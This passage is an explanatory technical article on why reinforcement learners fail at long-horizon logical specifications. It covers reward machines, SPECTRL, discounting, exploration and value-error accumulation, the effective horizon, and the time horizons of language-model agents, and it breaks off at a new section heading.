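# Myopia in reinforcement learning on long-horizon specifications, and how planning over the specification helps

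## What is a long-horizon specification, and how does a learner receive it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent or the learner, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards for what happens there, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and grasp objects. However, someone has to write the rewards, which is awkward for a task with several stages. In the tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the fact that a reward function has to both define the task and guide the learner towards doing it. The same four researchers give an example in a *Communications of the ACM* article of the same title (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). A warehouse robot rewarded only for avoiding obstacles may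 never move, while one rewarded too much for deliveries may take dangerous shortcuts.

A specification is a logical formula that is true or false of any run of the environment, depending on whether the run completes the task. "Visit X or E, then C, and stay clear of the obstacles throughout" becomes a specification once it is written in a formal language. The horizon of a task is the number of steps over which the learner has to carry it out or look ahead. A specification is long-horizon when completing it takes many steps, usually by way of several intermediate places, though there is no exact threshold. In such tasks, an early choice may decide success long before the task is complete, and learners often get that choice wrong.

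### The environment and the simulator

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $\eta$ over the states in which a run may begin, and a transition function $P$, where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. For a robot on a warehouse floor, the state can be its position $(x,y)$ and the action a velocity $(v_x,v_y)$. A run is the resulting sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$

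A policy $\pi$ is the learner's rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case, it takes the current state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. Fixing the policy determines the probability of every run, because each step draws an action from the policy and then the next state from $P$.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities $P$. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual assumption that the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting point, but can find out about the transitions only through a simulator with two functions. Calling reset() puts the system back at the start. Calling step(a) performs action $a$, samples the next state according to $P$, and returns it. The simulator may be software or the physical robot itself. Because the learner sees only samples,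 it has no information about a wall or a missing doorway until some run has gone there.

In the traditional setting, a reward function $r(s,a)$ then attaches a number to each state and action. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the value of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. When the task has a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, algorithms can instead maximise the plain expected sum of the first $H$ rewards, with no discount.

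### A task that needs memory

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express many ordinary tasks. Suppose the robot starts in region A and must go to X, return to A, and then visit E. As the 2026 article explains, before the robot has visited X, the reward must be higher for reaching X than for reaching E, or the robot has a reason to skip X. After it has visited X, the reward must be higher for reaching E, or the robot has a reason to return to X or stay there. But $r(s,a)$ assigns each state-action pair a single number regardless of what came before, so it cannot satisfy both conditions.

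The policy has the same problem if its only input is the robot's coordinates. At the start of the run, the robot is in A and should head for X. Later it is in A again, perhaps at the same coordinates, and should head for E, but the policy has to treat the two moments alike.

The remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. A task automaton is a finite-state machine that records how much of the specification the run has completed so far. For this errand four states are enough:

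- $u_0$: the robot has not yet been to X;
- $u_1$: it has been to X and must return to A;
- $u_2$: it has returned to A and must visit E;
- $u_3$: it has finished.

The machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ when the robot enters X, from $u_1$ to $u_2$ when the robot next enters A, and so on. The learner works with pairs $(s,u)$ of an environment state and an automaton state. Entering X can therefore earn a reward in $u_0$ but not in $u_2$, and the policy can choose different actions at the same spot in A depending on $u$.

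A reward machine is a task automaton that also outputs rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a finite set of states $U$ with a starting state $u_0$, a set of terminal states $F$, and two functions. The function $\delta_u$ gives the machine's next state, and $\delta_r$ gives the reward function that applies in its current state. A separate labelling function $L$ connects the machine to the environment by listing which relevant events have just occurred, such as "the robot is at the coffee machine". In the paper's example, a robot must take coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in $u_0$ until the robot picks up the coffee, then moves to $u_1$. Reaching the office from $u_1$ earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the run with no reward.

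These rewards depend on history if one looks only at the environment states in $S$, but they depend only on the present once the state is a pair in $S \times U$. The enlarged system is therefore an MDP in its own right:

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

for any $u$ that is not terminal. The learner needs no extra knowledge of the environment to sample from it. It calls step(a) as before, reads off the labels, and updates $u$. Standard algorithms then apply without change, including Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. Alur and colleagues describe this as the usual route from a specification to a policy: translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the MDP, attach rewards, and run an existing algorithm.

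Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine, because its memory is finite, can distinguish only those histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It therefore cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the robot has entered a room. Errands such as "X, then A, then E" are well within this limit.

### The SPECTRL language

Writing the automaton by hand is possible, but for a long task it is tedious and easy to get wrong. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed a small language, SPECTRL, from which a compiler can build the automaton. Its basic pieces are predicates, which are true or false of a single state. "Reach x" is true when the robot is within distance 1 of the point x, and "avoid O" is true when the robot is outside the region O. Users can define further predicates of their own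 and combine them with "and" and "or". If $b$ stands for any predicate, the whole grammar of specifications is

$$\varphi ::= \text{achieve } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ ensuring } b \;\mid\; \varphi_1;\varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \text{ or } \varphi_2.$$

The later papers sometimes write "Eventually" instead of "achieve". The 2025 tutorial gives each construct the following meaning on a finite run.

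| Construct | What it demands | A run $s_0,\dots,s_t$ satisfies it if |
|---|---|---|
| achieve $b$ | Reach a state where $b$ holds | $b$ holds at some $s_i$ with $i \le t$ |
| $\varphi$ ensuring $b$ | Do $\varphi$ and keep $b$ true all the while | the run satisfies $\varphi$, and $b$ holds at every $s_i$ with $i \le t$ |
| $\varphi_1;\varphi_2$ | Do $\varphi_1$, then $\varphi_2$ | for some $i < t$, the part $s_0,\dots,s_i$ satisfies $\varphi_1$ and the part $s_{i+1},\dots,s_t$ satisfies $\varphi_2$ |
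| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | Do either one | the run satisfies $\varphi_1$ or it satisfies $\varphi_2$ |

An infinite run satisfies a formula if some finite beginning of it does. Under "achieve X; achieve C", the robot may therefore visit C before X, but it must still return to C after reaching X. An "ensuring" condition applies only while the robot is carrying out the task, so a robot that bumps into an obstacle after finishing has still satisfied the formula.

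The SPECTRL compiler produces an automaton called a task monitor, which has a finite set of states, like a reward machine, but also has registers that hold real numbers. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that must reach a point q and then a point p without running out of fuel or entering an obstacle. The monitor for this task has four states and four registers. One register stores the closest the robot has come to the obstacle, and another stores the lowest fuel level so far. The compiler uses such values to construct rewards that give partial credit. Because a subtask may count as complete at any of several moments, the policy chooses when the monitor moves to its next state as well as how the robot moves.

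### The running example

One example recurs across the papers on this problem, with small changes of lettering. A robot moves through connected rooms. It starts somewhere in region A, must visit either X or E, must then visit C, and must avoid the obstacle region O the whole time. In SPECTRL:

$$\big((\text{achieve } X \text{ or achieve } E);\ \text{achieve } C\big)\ \text{ensuring avoid } O.$$

X and E are subgoals, or sets of states that the robot must reach as one step of the specification. The version in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) has nine rooms. A is at the bottom left, X at the top left, E at the bottom right and C at the top right, and the obstacle is between A and X.

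The formula allows the robot to finish in two ways, A to X to C and A to E to C, but only the first is good because the building has no direct route from E to C. A robot that has gone to E would at best have to double back, and if the task has a limit of $H$ steps, it may run out of time. The learner does not know at the start that this route is missing, because the formula does not describe the layout of the rooms and the learner does not know the environment's transitions. The layout is also missing from the abstract graph, a map of subgoals and the subtasks between them that planning methods derive from the formula.

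The learner therefore receives the complete task in readable form, including its order, alternatives and safety condition, but it observes the environment only one sampled step at a time.

### How SPECTRL relates to temporal logic

Many papers in the field use linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard logic for describing sequences of events, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". "Eventually $p$" holds of a run if $p$ is true at some step, and "always $p$" holds if $p$ is true at every step. "Next $p$" holds if $p$ is true one step later. "$p$ until $q$" holds if $q$ becomes true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before that. Until can be used to define the first two, since "eventually $q$" is the same as "true until $q$", and "always $p$" is the same as "not eventually not $p$". If the regions do not overlap, the running example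 in LTL is "not O until (X or E, and from there not O until C)". SPECTRL's "achieve" corresponds to eventually and its "ensuring" to always. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes SPECTRL as a finitary fragment of LTL, which means that a finite stretch of a run is enough to show that the task is done. Full LTL can also express tasks such as patrolling an area for ever ("always eventually at the gate"), which no finite stretch can confirm or rule out.

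### What the learner should maximise

With a specification $\varphi$ in place of a reward function, the value of a policy is its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run produced by the policy completes the task. The learning problem is to find

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\zeta \sim \pi}(\zeta \text{ satisfies } \varphi),$$

where $\zeta$ is a run and the transition probabilities are unknown. A run that completes the task scores 1 and any other run scores 0. A slow success is worth as much as a fast one, provided it falls within the horizon if there is one. Discounted return is different in just this respect, because it also depends on when things happen.

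Jothimurugan and colleagues' tutorial has a four-state environment in which the two objectives lead to different choices. The specification is "achieve $s_1$", with no time limit. From the start, action $a_1$ leads with equal probability to the goal $s_1$ or to a dead end. Action $a_2$ leads to a waiting state, where the system moves to the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise stays put. The system never leaves the goal or the dead end. Action $a_2$ has the higher probability of satisfying the specification. It succeeds with probability 1, because the system eventually reaches the goal however small $\varepsilon$ is, while $a_1$ succeeds with probability 0.5.

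Now replace the specification with the obvious reward, 1 for each step spent in $s_1$. The discounted returns are

$$J(a_1) = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad J(a_2) = \frac{\varepsilon\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these come to 4.5 and about 0.74, so the coin toss is valued about six times as highly as the certain success. Setting the two expressions equal shows that $a_1$ has the higher value whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is one in nine for $\gamma = 0.9$. Raising $\gamma$ lowers that threshold but never brings it to zero. The learner cannot pick a safe $\gamma$ in advance, because $\varepsilon$ is one of the transition probabilities it does not know. Alur and colleagues proved a more general version of this mismatch, which limits what any translation into discounted rewards can guarantee.

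A policy that takes $a_1$ here is optimal for the discounted problem but wrong for the task, so the error does not come from bad training.

### What "myopia" means

Myopia is choosing what looks best for the next reward or subgoal at the expense of completing the whole task. In the running example, the myopic robot goes to E, collects whatever credit the first stage offers, and then cannot get to C. (Writing on AI alignment also uses "myopic" for agents that designers deliberately train to ignore the later consequences of their actions. That is a different matter.)

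Myopia can come from the objective itself. In the four-state environment, even a perfect optimiser of discounted reward chooses a fast option that may fail over a slow one that is certain to succeed. Myopia can also arise during learning, when the learner finds an easy early reward and settles for it. Bansal's earlier overview, also titled *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, explains the running example this way, saying that the algorithms learn to go to E first because no obstacle is in the way. Splitting the task into subgoals can also cause myopia, because a policy that learns only to reach the next region may enter it at a bad spot. In a nine-room environment of Ambadkar and colleagues, for example, the intermediate region contains a trap from which the robot can never get out.

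## Why do reinforcement learners favour near rewards over distant goals?

A reinforcement learner can fail to pursue a distant goal for several largely separate reasons. The discount factor may reduce the goal's value to almost nothing, or random exploration may never reach it. The learner's value estimates, which build up backwards from the goal, may be badly wrong by the time they reach the start. An easier reward nearby may also shape the policy before the learner has found anything better. These causes usually occur together in real training runs, but they work differently, so fixing one can leave the others in place.

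### Discounting

With a discount factor of $\gamma$, a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The middle column below gives the discounted value of a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The last column gives how much of that value a robot loses by taking two extra steps to reach the reward, $\gamma^k - \gamma^{k+2}$.

| Steps to the reward | Present value | Loss from a two-step detour |
|---|---|---|
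| 10 | 0.904 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0073 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 |

Engineers often describe a discount factor by its effective look-ahead, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the sum of the weights on all future steps, $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the weights add up to 100, as they would for a learner that counted the next 100 steps in full and ignored everything after them. At 0.9 the look-ahead is 10 steps, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. Rewards beyond the look-ahead still count, however. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its undiscounted value.

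Discounting can make a learner give up a distant goal when a nearer reward competes with it. If the goal is the only reward, a perfect optimiser will still walk the thousand steps to collect it, because its present value of 0.00004 is greater than zero. But a reward of 0.1 that is ten steps away has a present value of about 0.09. A goal worth 1 falls below that once it is 240 steps away, so the optimal policy takes the small reward if it cannot have both. The four-state environment of the previous section involved the same trade-off, except that the drawback of the nearer option was risk instead of a smaller reward.

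Discounting also makes distant goals harder to learn, even when no nearer reward competes with them. The last column of the table shows the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, point out that when the only reward is for reaching the goal, this gap shrinks exponentially with distance from it. Suppose the learner's value estimates are off by about 0.01. Ten steps from the goal, the gap is 0.018, so the learner can still tell a good move from a wasted one. A hundred steps away, the error is larger than the gap, and the choice of action is close to a guess.

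### Undirected exploration

A learner has to reach a goal at least once before it can value it. Suppose a task is a chain of $H$ steps with two actions at each, where one action moves forward, the other ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the far end. A learner that picks at random reaches the reward with probability $(1/2)^H$, which is one attempt in 1,024 for $H = 10$ and about one in a million for $H = 20$. For $H = 50$, a simulator that ran a million attempts a second would need about 36 years on average to produce one success. Until the first success, every attempt returns zero, so the learner has no reason to prefer one action to the other.

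The chain is hard only because the exploration is undirected. A learner that remembered how far each attempt got, went back there and tried the untested action would need at most $H + 1$ attempts. But the most widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms (those that represent the policy or its values with a neural network) explore by adding randomness to their current behaviour. In some environments, no search strategy helps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that for any algorithm, any number of actions $A$ and any horizon $T$, there is a deterministic environment that the algorithm needs at least about $T A^T/2$ steps to solve. Their proof uses an environment in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward, so the learner may have to try nearly all $A^T$ sequences.

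When a specification has several stages, random exploration rarely completes the whole task, because the chances of completing each stage multiply. If random motion takes the robot into X on one run in 100, and from there to C on one in 100 of those runs, the robot will earn a reward for completing the whole task on one run in 10,000.

### Value estimates that build on other estimates

Many algorithms learn by temporal-difference (TD) updates. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the learner moves its estimate towards

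$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is its own current estimate of the return that follows action $a'$ in the next state. Imagine a corridor with a reward at the end and all estimates at zero. The first useful update changes only the estimate for the last step, the next round changes the one before it, and so on. As *GTRL* (2026) puts it, each backup carries value information one step, so a goal $T$ steps away needs on the order of $T$ backups. After ten rounds the start of the corridor can reflect a reward ten steps away, but not one 200 steps away. For a while the near reward is the only one that the learner's estimates at the start contain.

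Each backup also carries over the error of the one before. If every update is 0.01 too high and there is no discount, the estimate 512 steps from the goal is 5.12 too high. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the error grows more slowly, but at 100 steps it is still 0.63, while the true value of a goal worth 1 is only 0.37. A constant upward error is a realistic assumption because the $\max$ in the update picks the next action with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

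In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a task called combination-lock. It has $H$ states in a row, each with one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends the learner back to the first state. The learner receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end. The team set $\gamma = 1$ to rule out discounting, and used a fixed dataset that covered the whole chain evenly to rule out exploration. They then compared two versions of DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning. One used the update above. The other used 64-step returns, which add up the rewards of 64 recorded steps before falling back on an estimate, and so need 64 times fewer backups. As $H$ grew from 256 to 4,096, the one-step version deteriorated faster. Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's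 estimates were much further from the true values. Within a single run, its estimates were worse for states further from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

The same team then tested whether more data would overcome the problem. They chose four simulated robotics tasks: a humanoid in a giant maze, an arm that rearranges eight cubes, and two button puzzles. For each task they generated up to a billion recorded transitions, about a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Changing only the length of the return, from one step to several, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. On the cubes, the improvement came from splitting the policy into an upper level that proposes a subgoal and a lower level that moves towards it. Park and colleagues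 argue that the right first move towards a distant goal depends on the layout of the whole environment, so the policy is hard to fit even when the values are perfect. Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value updates and the policy's horizon, and it was the only one with non-trivial success on all four tasks. It did not completely master any of them, and they say that two levels only mitigate the accumulation of error.

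Using whole recorded runs instead of estimates (the Monte Carlo approach) avoids the accumulation altogether, but the results are noisier the longer the run. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, therefore proposed joining segments. In a deterministic environment, if $w$ lies on a shortest path from $s$ to $g$, the value of reaching $g$ from $s$ is the product of the values of the two halves:

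$$V(s,g) = V(s,w)\,V(w,g).$$

Each update can then double the distance covered instead of adding one step, and in the best case about $\log_2 T$ rounds are enough.

In *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Jeon and Lee (2026) extended this by always splitting at the midpoint and training the short segments before the long ones that depend on them. For a segment of 2,048 steps with 64-step returns, the longest chain of dependent estimates falls from 31 to 5. On combination-lock, their method's error stayed nearly flat as the horizon grew from 256 to 2,048, while the error of the two rival methods rose steeply. They report the following average success rates on five of the hardest robotics tasks.

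| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One-step TD | 11% |
| Multi-step TD | 49% |
| *Transitive RL* | 45% |
| SHARSA (two-level policy) | 55% |
| Jeon and Lee's method | 64% |

The order of learning mattered a great deal. When Jeon and Lee reversed it in the humanoid maze, so that long segments came before short ones, success fell from 93% to 18%. Horizon alone does not explain the results, since SHARSA still did better on the cube tasks (74% against 37% with four cubes), which have shorter horizons than the maze. These experiments show that distant goals are hard to value correctly, which can lead a learner to choose a near reward when there is one. They do not show a learner making that choice, because they offered no near reward.

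### Early rewards steer what the learner sees next

The fourth cause arises even when the learner's estimates are accurate. Suppose a learner has two options at the start. Going left earns 1 at once. Going right earns 10, but only if the next ten choices, each between two actions, are all correct. While the learner still acts at random, going right is worth $10/1{,}024$, or about 0.01, and going left is worth 1, so accurate estimates favour going left.

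As the learner goes left more often, its data change. At first, half of its runs go right, and it can expect to find the large reward about once in 2,048 runs. Once it goes left 99% of the time, that falls to once in 102,400. The learner therefore collects less data about the large reward as it gets better at collecting the small one. More training of the same kind makes this worse, and a more efficient algorithm can too, if it commits to the left sooner. This mechanism explains why the robot settles on E, which Jothimurugan and colleagues describe as a matter of chance.

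An early reward can also help the learner reach a later one, if it lies on the way. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, studied a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that learned to carry out chains of operations with a reward only for the correct final answer. Trained on a mixture of short and long chains, it learned the short ones first, which made slightly longer ones learnable. It progressed smoothly when the lengths in the mixture rose gradually, but stalled on long plateaus when there were large gaps between them. In the left-or-right example, the early reward can't help in this way because nothing learned on the left is useful on the right.

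### Does deep reinforcement learning work only where a short look-ahead is enough?

Laidlaw and colleagues asked why algorithms that explore at random succeed at all when their worst case is so bad. They assembled 155 deterministic environments (67 from Atari games, 55 from a collection of procedurally generated games, and 33 small grid worlds) with horizons between 10 and 200 steps. They then used a program to enumerate every state of each environment, so they could compute exact values and compare them with what the algorithms learned.

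They found that, surprisingly, an agent could act optimally in about two-thirds of the environments by valuing each action as if all later actions would be random, then taking the action with the highest value. This fails in the left-or-right example, where random play makes the wrong side look better. PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of the 104 environments where this method works, but in only 15 of the 51 where it fails.

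The effective horizon generalises this idea. Consider a simple planner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, completes each one $m$ times with random play, averages the returns, and commits to the first action of the best sequence. It repeats this for each of the $T$ steps of the task, at a total cost of

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

steps. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent $k + \log_A m$ with which the planner finds an optimal policy at least half the time. In the left-or-right example the planner needs $k = 8$. With the first eight actions chosen well, three are left to chance, and the right side averages $10/8 = 1.25$, which finally beats 1.

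For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN both solved that task in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst-case formula gives about $10^{25}$. Across the 95 environments where PPO found an optimal policy, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number predicted from the effective horizon, compared with 0.24 for the prediction from the full horizon.

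Reinforcement learners therefore do favour near rewards, but a short look-ahead, or effective horizon, can be enough even when rewards come late. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, every correct action adds 1 to a reward that arrives only at the end of the run. The effective horizon is still short, because acting at random after a good first action scores better than acting at random after a bad one. When only one sequence of actions earns any reward, the effective horizon is as long as the task. Its length depends on whether a good early choice improves the outcome even if the learner chooses badly afterwards. Going to X may not improve the outcome in this way when success also depends on a long and precise route to C.

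The study's main limits are that its environments were deterministic, had discrete actions and were fairly short. A sequel, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), extended the measure to stochastic environments and again found PPO most likely to succeed where a few steps of planning on top of random play were enough. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) suggests, on theoretical grounds, that this is because deep reinforcement learning approximates a policy conditioned on a high reward, which is not the same as planning for one.

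### Choosing a short horizon on purpose

Practitioners still often lower $\gamma$ deliberately, partly to reduce variance. If each step's reward carries independent noise of variance 1, the discounted return has variance $1/(1-\gamma^2)$. That is about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 5 at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the learner with $\gamma = 0.9$ needs roughly a tenth of the data to estimate its returns equally well. Lowering $\gamma$ also reduces the error that builds up through TD updates. A constant error of 0.01 per update can grow to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ but only to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Jothimurugan and colleagues count the priority of near-term outcomes among the advantages of discounted rewards, because it allows Q-learning and similar methods to converge.

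The other reason is overfitting. A learner with limited data gets some transition probabilities wrong, and a long plan has more chances to rely on an error than a short one. A robot that has crossed a slippery ledge safely on all three tries may plan a long route that crosses it again, whereas a robot that looks only ten steps ahead has less use for the ledge. So the best $\gamma$ for training may be lower than the one that reflects what the designer wants, and the gap should narrow as the learner gathers more data.

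Training on distant goals can even damage a policy's performance on near ones. Zhou and colleagues trained policies to imitate recorded behaviour, giving each one a state from later in the same recording as its goal. At test time a perfect planner supplied all the policies with nearby subgoals, so the test was equally difficult for each. The policies that had trained on more distant goals did much worse, though the effect was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning. This happens because a distant goal provides little information about the next action. If a robot has to move three objects, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement does not determine which object to pick up first. The policy learns to rely less on its goal, and continues to do so when the goal is near.

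*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives examples in which a short horizon keeps a learner from identifying the better choice. In one, a greedy action earns 1 at each of $H+1$ steps, but taking it even once brings a penalty of $M$ just after the learner's window closes. With $H = 10$ and $M = 100$, the greedy policy scores 11 inside the window and $-89$ overall, while the patient policy scores 0 in both. A learner that sees only the window will choose the greedy policy however much data it has. In another example, two first actions lead to recordings that look identical within the window and differ only at the end, so no algorithm restricted to such windows can tell which action was better.

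Nidadala and Guthi present this as a limit on the kind of horizon reduction that Park and colleagues recommend, but the greedy example applies only to part of it. A 64-step return includes an estimate of the value remaining after step 64, so a penalty at step 65 still counts once the estimate reflects it. The example does apply to learners that cut off the return without such an estimate, and a low enough $\gamma$ has much the same effect. These are also constructed worst cases, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs.

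### What about pretrained language-model agents?

In the 2021 talk that presented their planning method, Jothimurugan and colleagues said that reinforcement learning is good at short-horizon tasks and poor at long ones. They meant control policies learned from scratch, for a robot moving through rooms and for a simulated arm that picks things up. Such a learner begins with random motion, whereas a language-model agent has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts.

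When exploring a chain of 100 steps, a learner that is right half the time at each step succeeds about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of them. The second learner therefore has many successes to learn from, even if the only reward is at the end.

The 2021 claim no longer describes what AI agents can do in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines an agent's "50% time horizon" as the human completion time of tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of solving. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put this horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. By November 2026, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth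 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The exact numbers are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. Fithian also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Human hours are also a different unit from the steps in $\gamma^k$. But no plausible correction would imply that these agents can manage only short tasks.

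The causes of short-sighted learning persist in how developers train such agents. Huang and colleagues proved that when the reward depends only on the final answer, the training signal for a nearly random policy becomes exponentially weak once problems exceed a critical length. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for language agents becomes less stable as interactions lengthen, because the same action may precede success in one run and failure in the next, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the horizon. To work around the difficulty, some developers lengthen the task gradually. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent trained first on long recordings split into pieces, then by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits. Others add rewards for intermediate progress, but Chen, Wang and Qu warn in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) that if the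 evaluation uses the same notion of progress, its scores may share the training's mistakes.

Longer training material is not always better here either. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained at several lengths. On one text-editing task, the agent trained at the 8K setting succeeded in five of eight attempts and the 16K agent in three of eight. Those counts are small, but the failed runs on a second task suggest a possible reason. The agent trained on longer material often had a working solution and then broke it by continuing to make corrections.

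Language agents may also look too few steps ahead when they act. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that for an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to $H/(k+1)$. The proof places the important rewards just beyond those $k$ steps, so it does not show how much agents lose on ordinary work.

The 2021 claim comes closest to holding where success is slow or hard to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. In one of METR's tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered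 none of them useful. Part of that difficulty comes from judgement rather than distance, but when a reward arrives months after the decision, pretraining does not shorten the delay.

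## How can equal rewards hide which subgoal leads to the goal?

In the left-or-right example, the small reward is unrelated to the large one, so a designer could remove it. The running example is harder to fix because going to E is a valid way to complete the first stage. A designer who wants to reward progress has to reward a visit to E, and the specification gives no reason to reward X more.

Jothimurugan and colleagues argue in their 2025 tutorial that a typical reward function for "X or E, then C" gives similar rewards for visiting X and visiting E, since only the structure of the environment distinguishes them. If the learner completes the first stage by visiting E, it "might struggle to reach C". In their 2021 talk, they compared this task with "visit X or E" alone, for which E is a good choice. Adding "then visit C" makes E the wrong choice, although the wording of the first stage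 doesn't change.

### Why the specification cannot separate X from E

Two buildings can have A, X, E, C and the obstacle in the same places but differ in where the door to C is. In the first, C has a door on the side facing X and a wall on the side facing E. In the second, the door and the wall are swapped. The formula is the same for both buildings, so a program that computes rewards from the formula and the positions of the regions will produce the same rewards. If those rewards favour X, they are right only in the first building.

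The task automaton has the same limitation. Two histories can share an automaton state if exactly the same continuations complete the task from each. After visiting X, the robot completes the task by reaching C without entering O, and after visiting E it has to do the same. The smallest automaton for the task therefore needs only four states:

- $u_0$: the robot has visited neither X nor E;
- $u_1$: it has visited one of them and must reach C;
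- $u_2$: it has finished;
- $u_3$: it has entered the obstacle and failed.

A reward machine that gives 1 for the move from $u_0$ to $u_1$ gives the same reward whether the robot enters X or E. The 2021 talk includes a hand-written reward function that works this way. One line of code raises a counter from 0 to 1 when the robot enters X, another does the same for E, and the program keeps no record of which region the robot entered.

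*LTL2Action* (2021) describes an equivalent operation on formulas, called LTL progression, which rewrites the instruction as the agent acts so that only the unfinished part remains. "Get coal or wood, then use the furnace" becomes "use the furnace" whichever fuel the agent picks up. This is harmless if the agent can reach the furnace equally well from the coal and from the wood. But "X or E, then C" also becomes "C" once the robot reaches X or E, even if it can't reach C from there.

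The learner still has the information it needs, because it also observes its position. Being in E with C still to visit and being in X with C still to visit are different pairs $(s,u)$, and they can have very different values. That is why the rewriting in *LTL2Action* preserves optimality guarantees. Arriving at X gives the same reward as arriving at E. The difference in their values comes from what happens afterwards, and the learner can discover it only by trying to reach C from each of them.

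Keeping X and E apart in the representation does not show which one leads to the goal either. In the abstract graph, X and E are separate vertices, and Jothimurugan and colleagues treat the missing route as an unknown cost on the edge from E to C, which the learner still has to measure.

### When "similar" means identical

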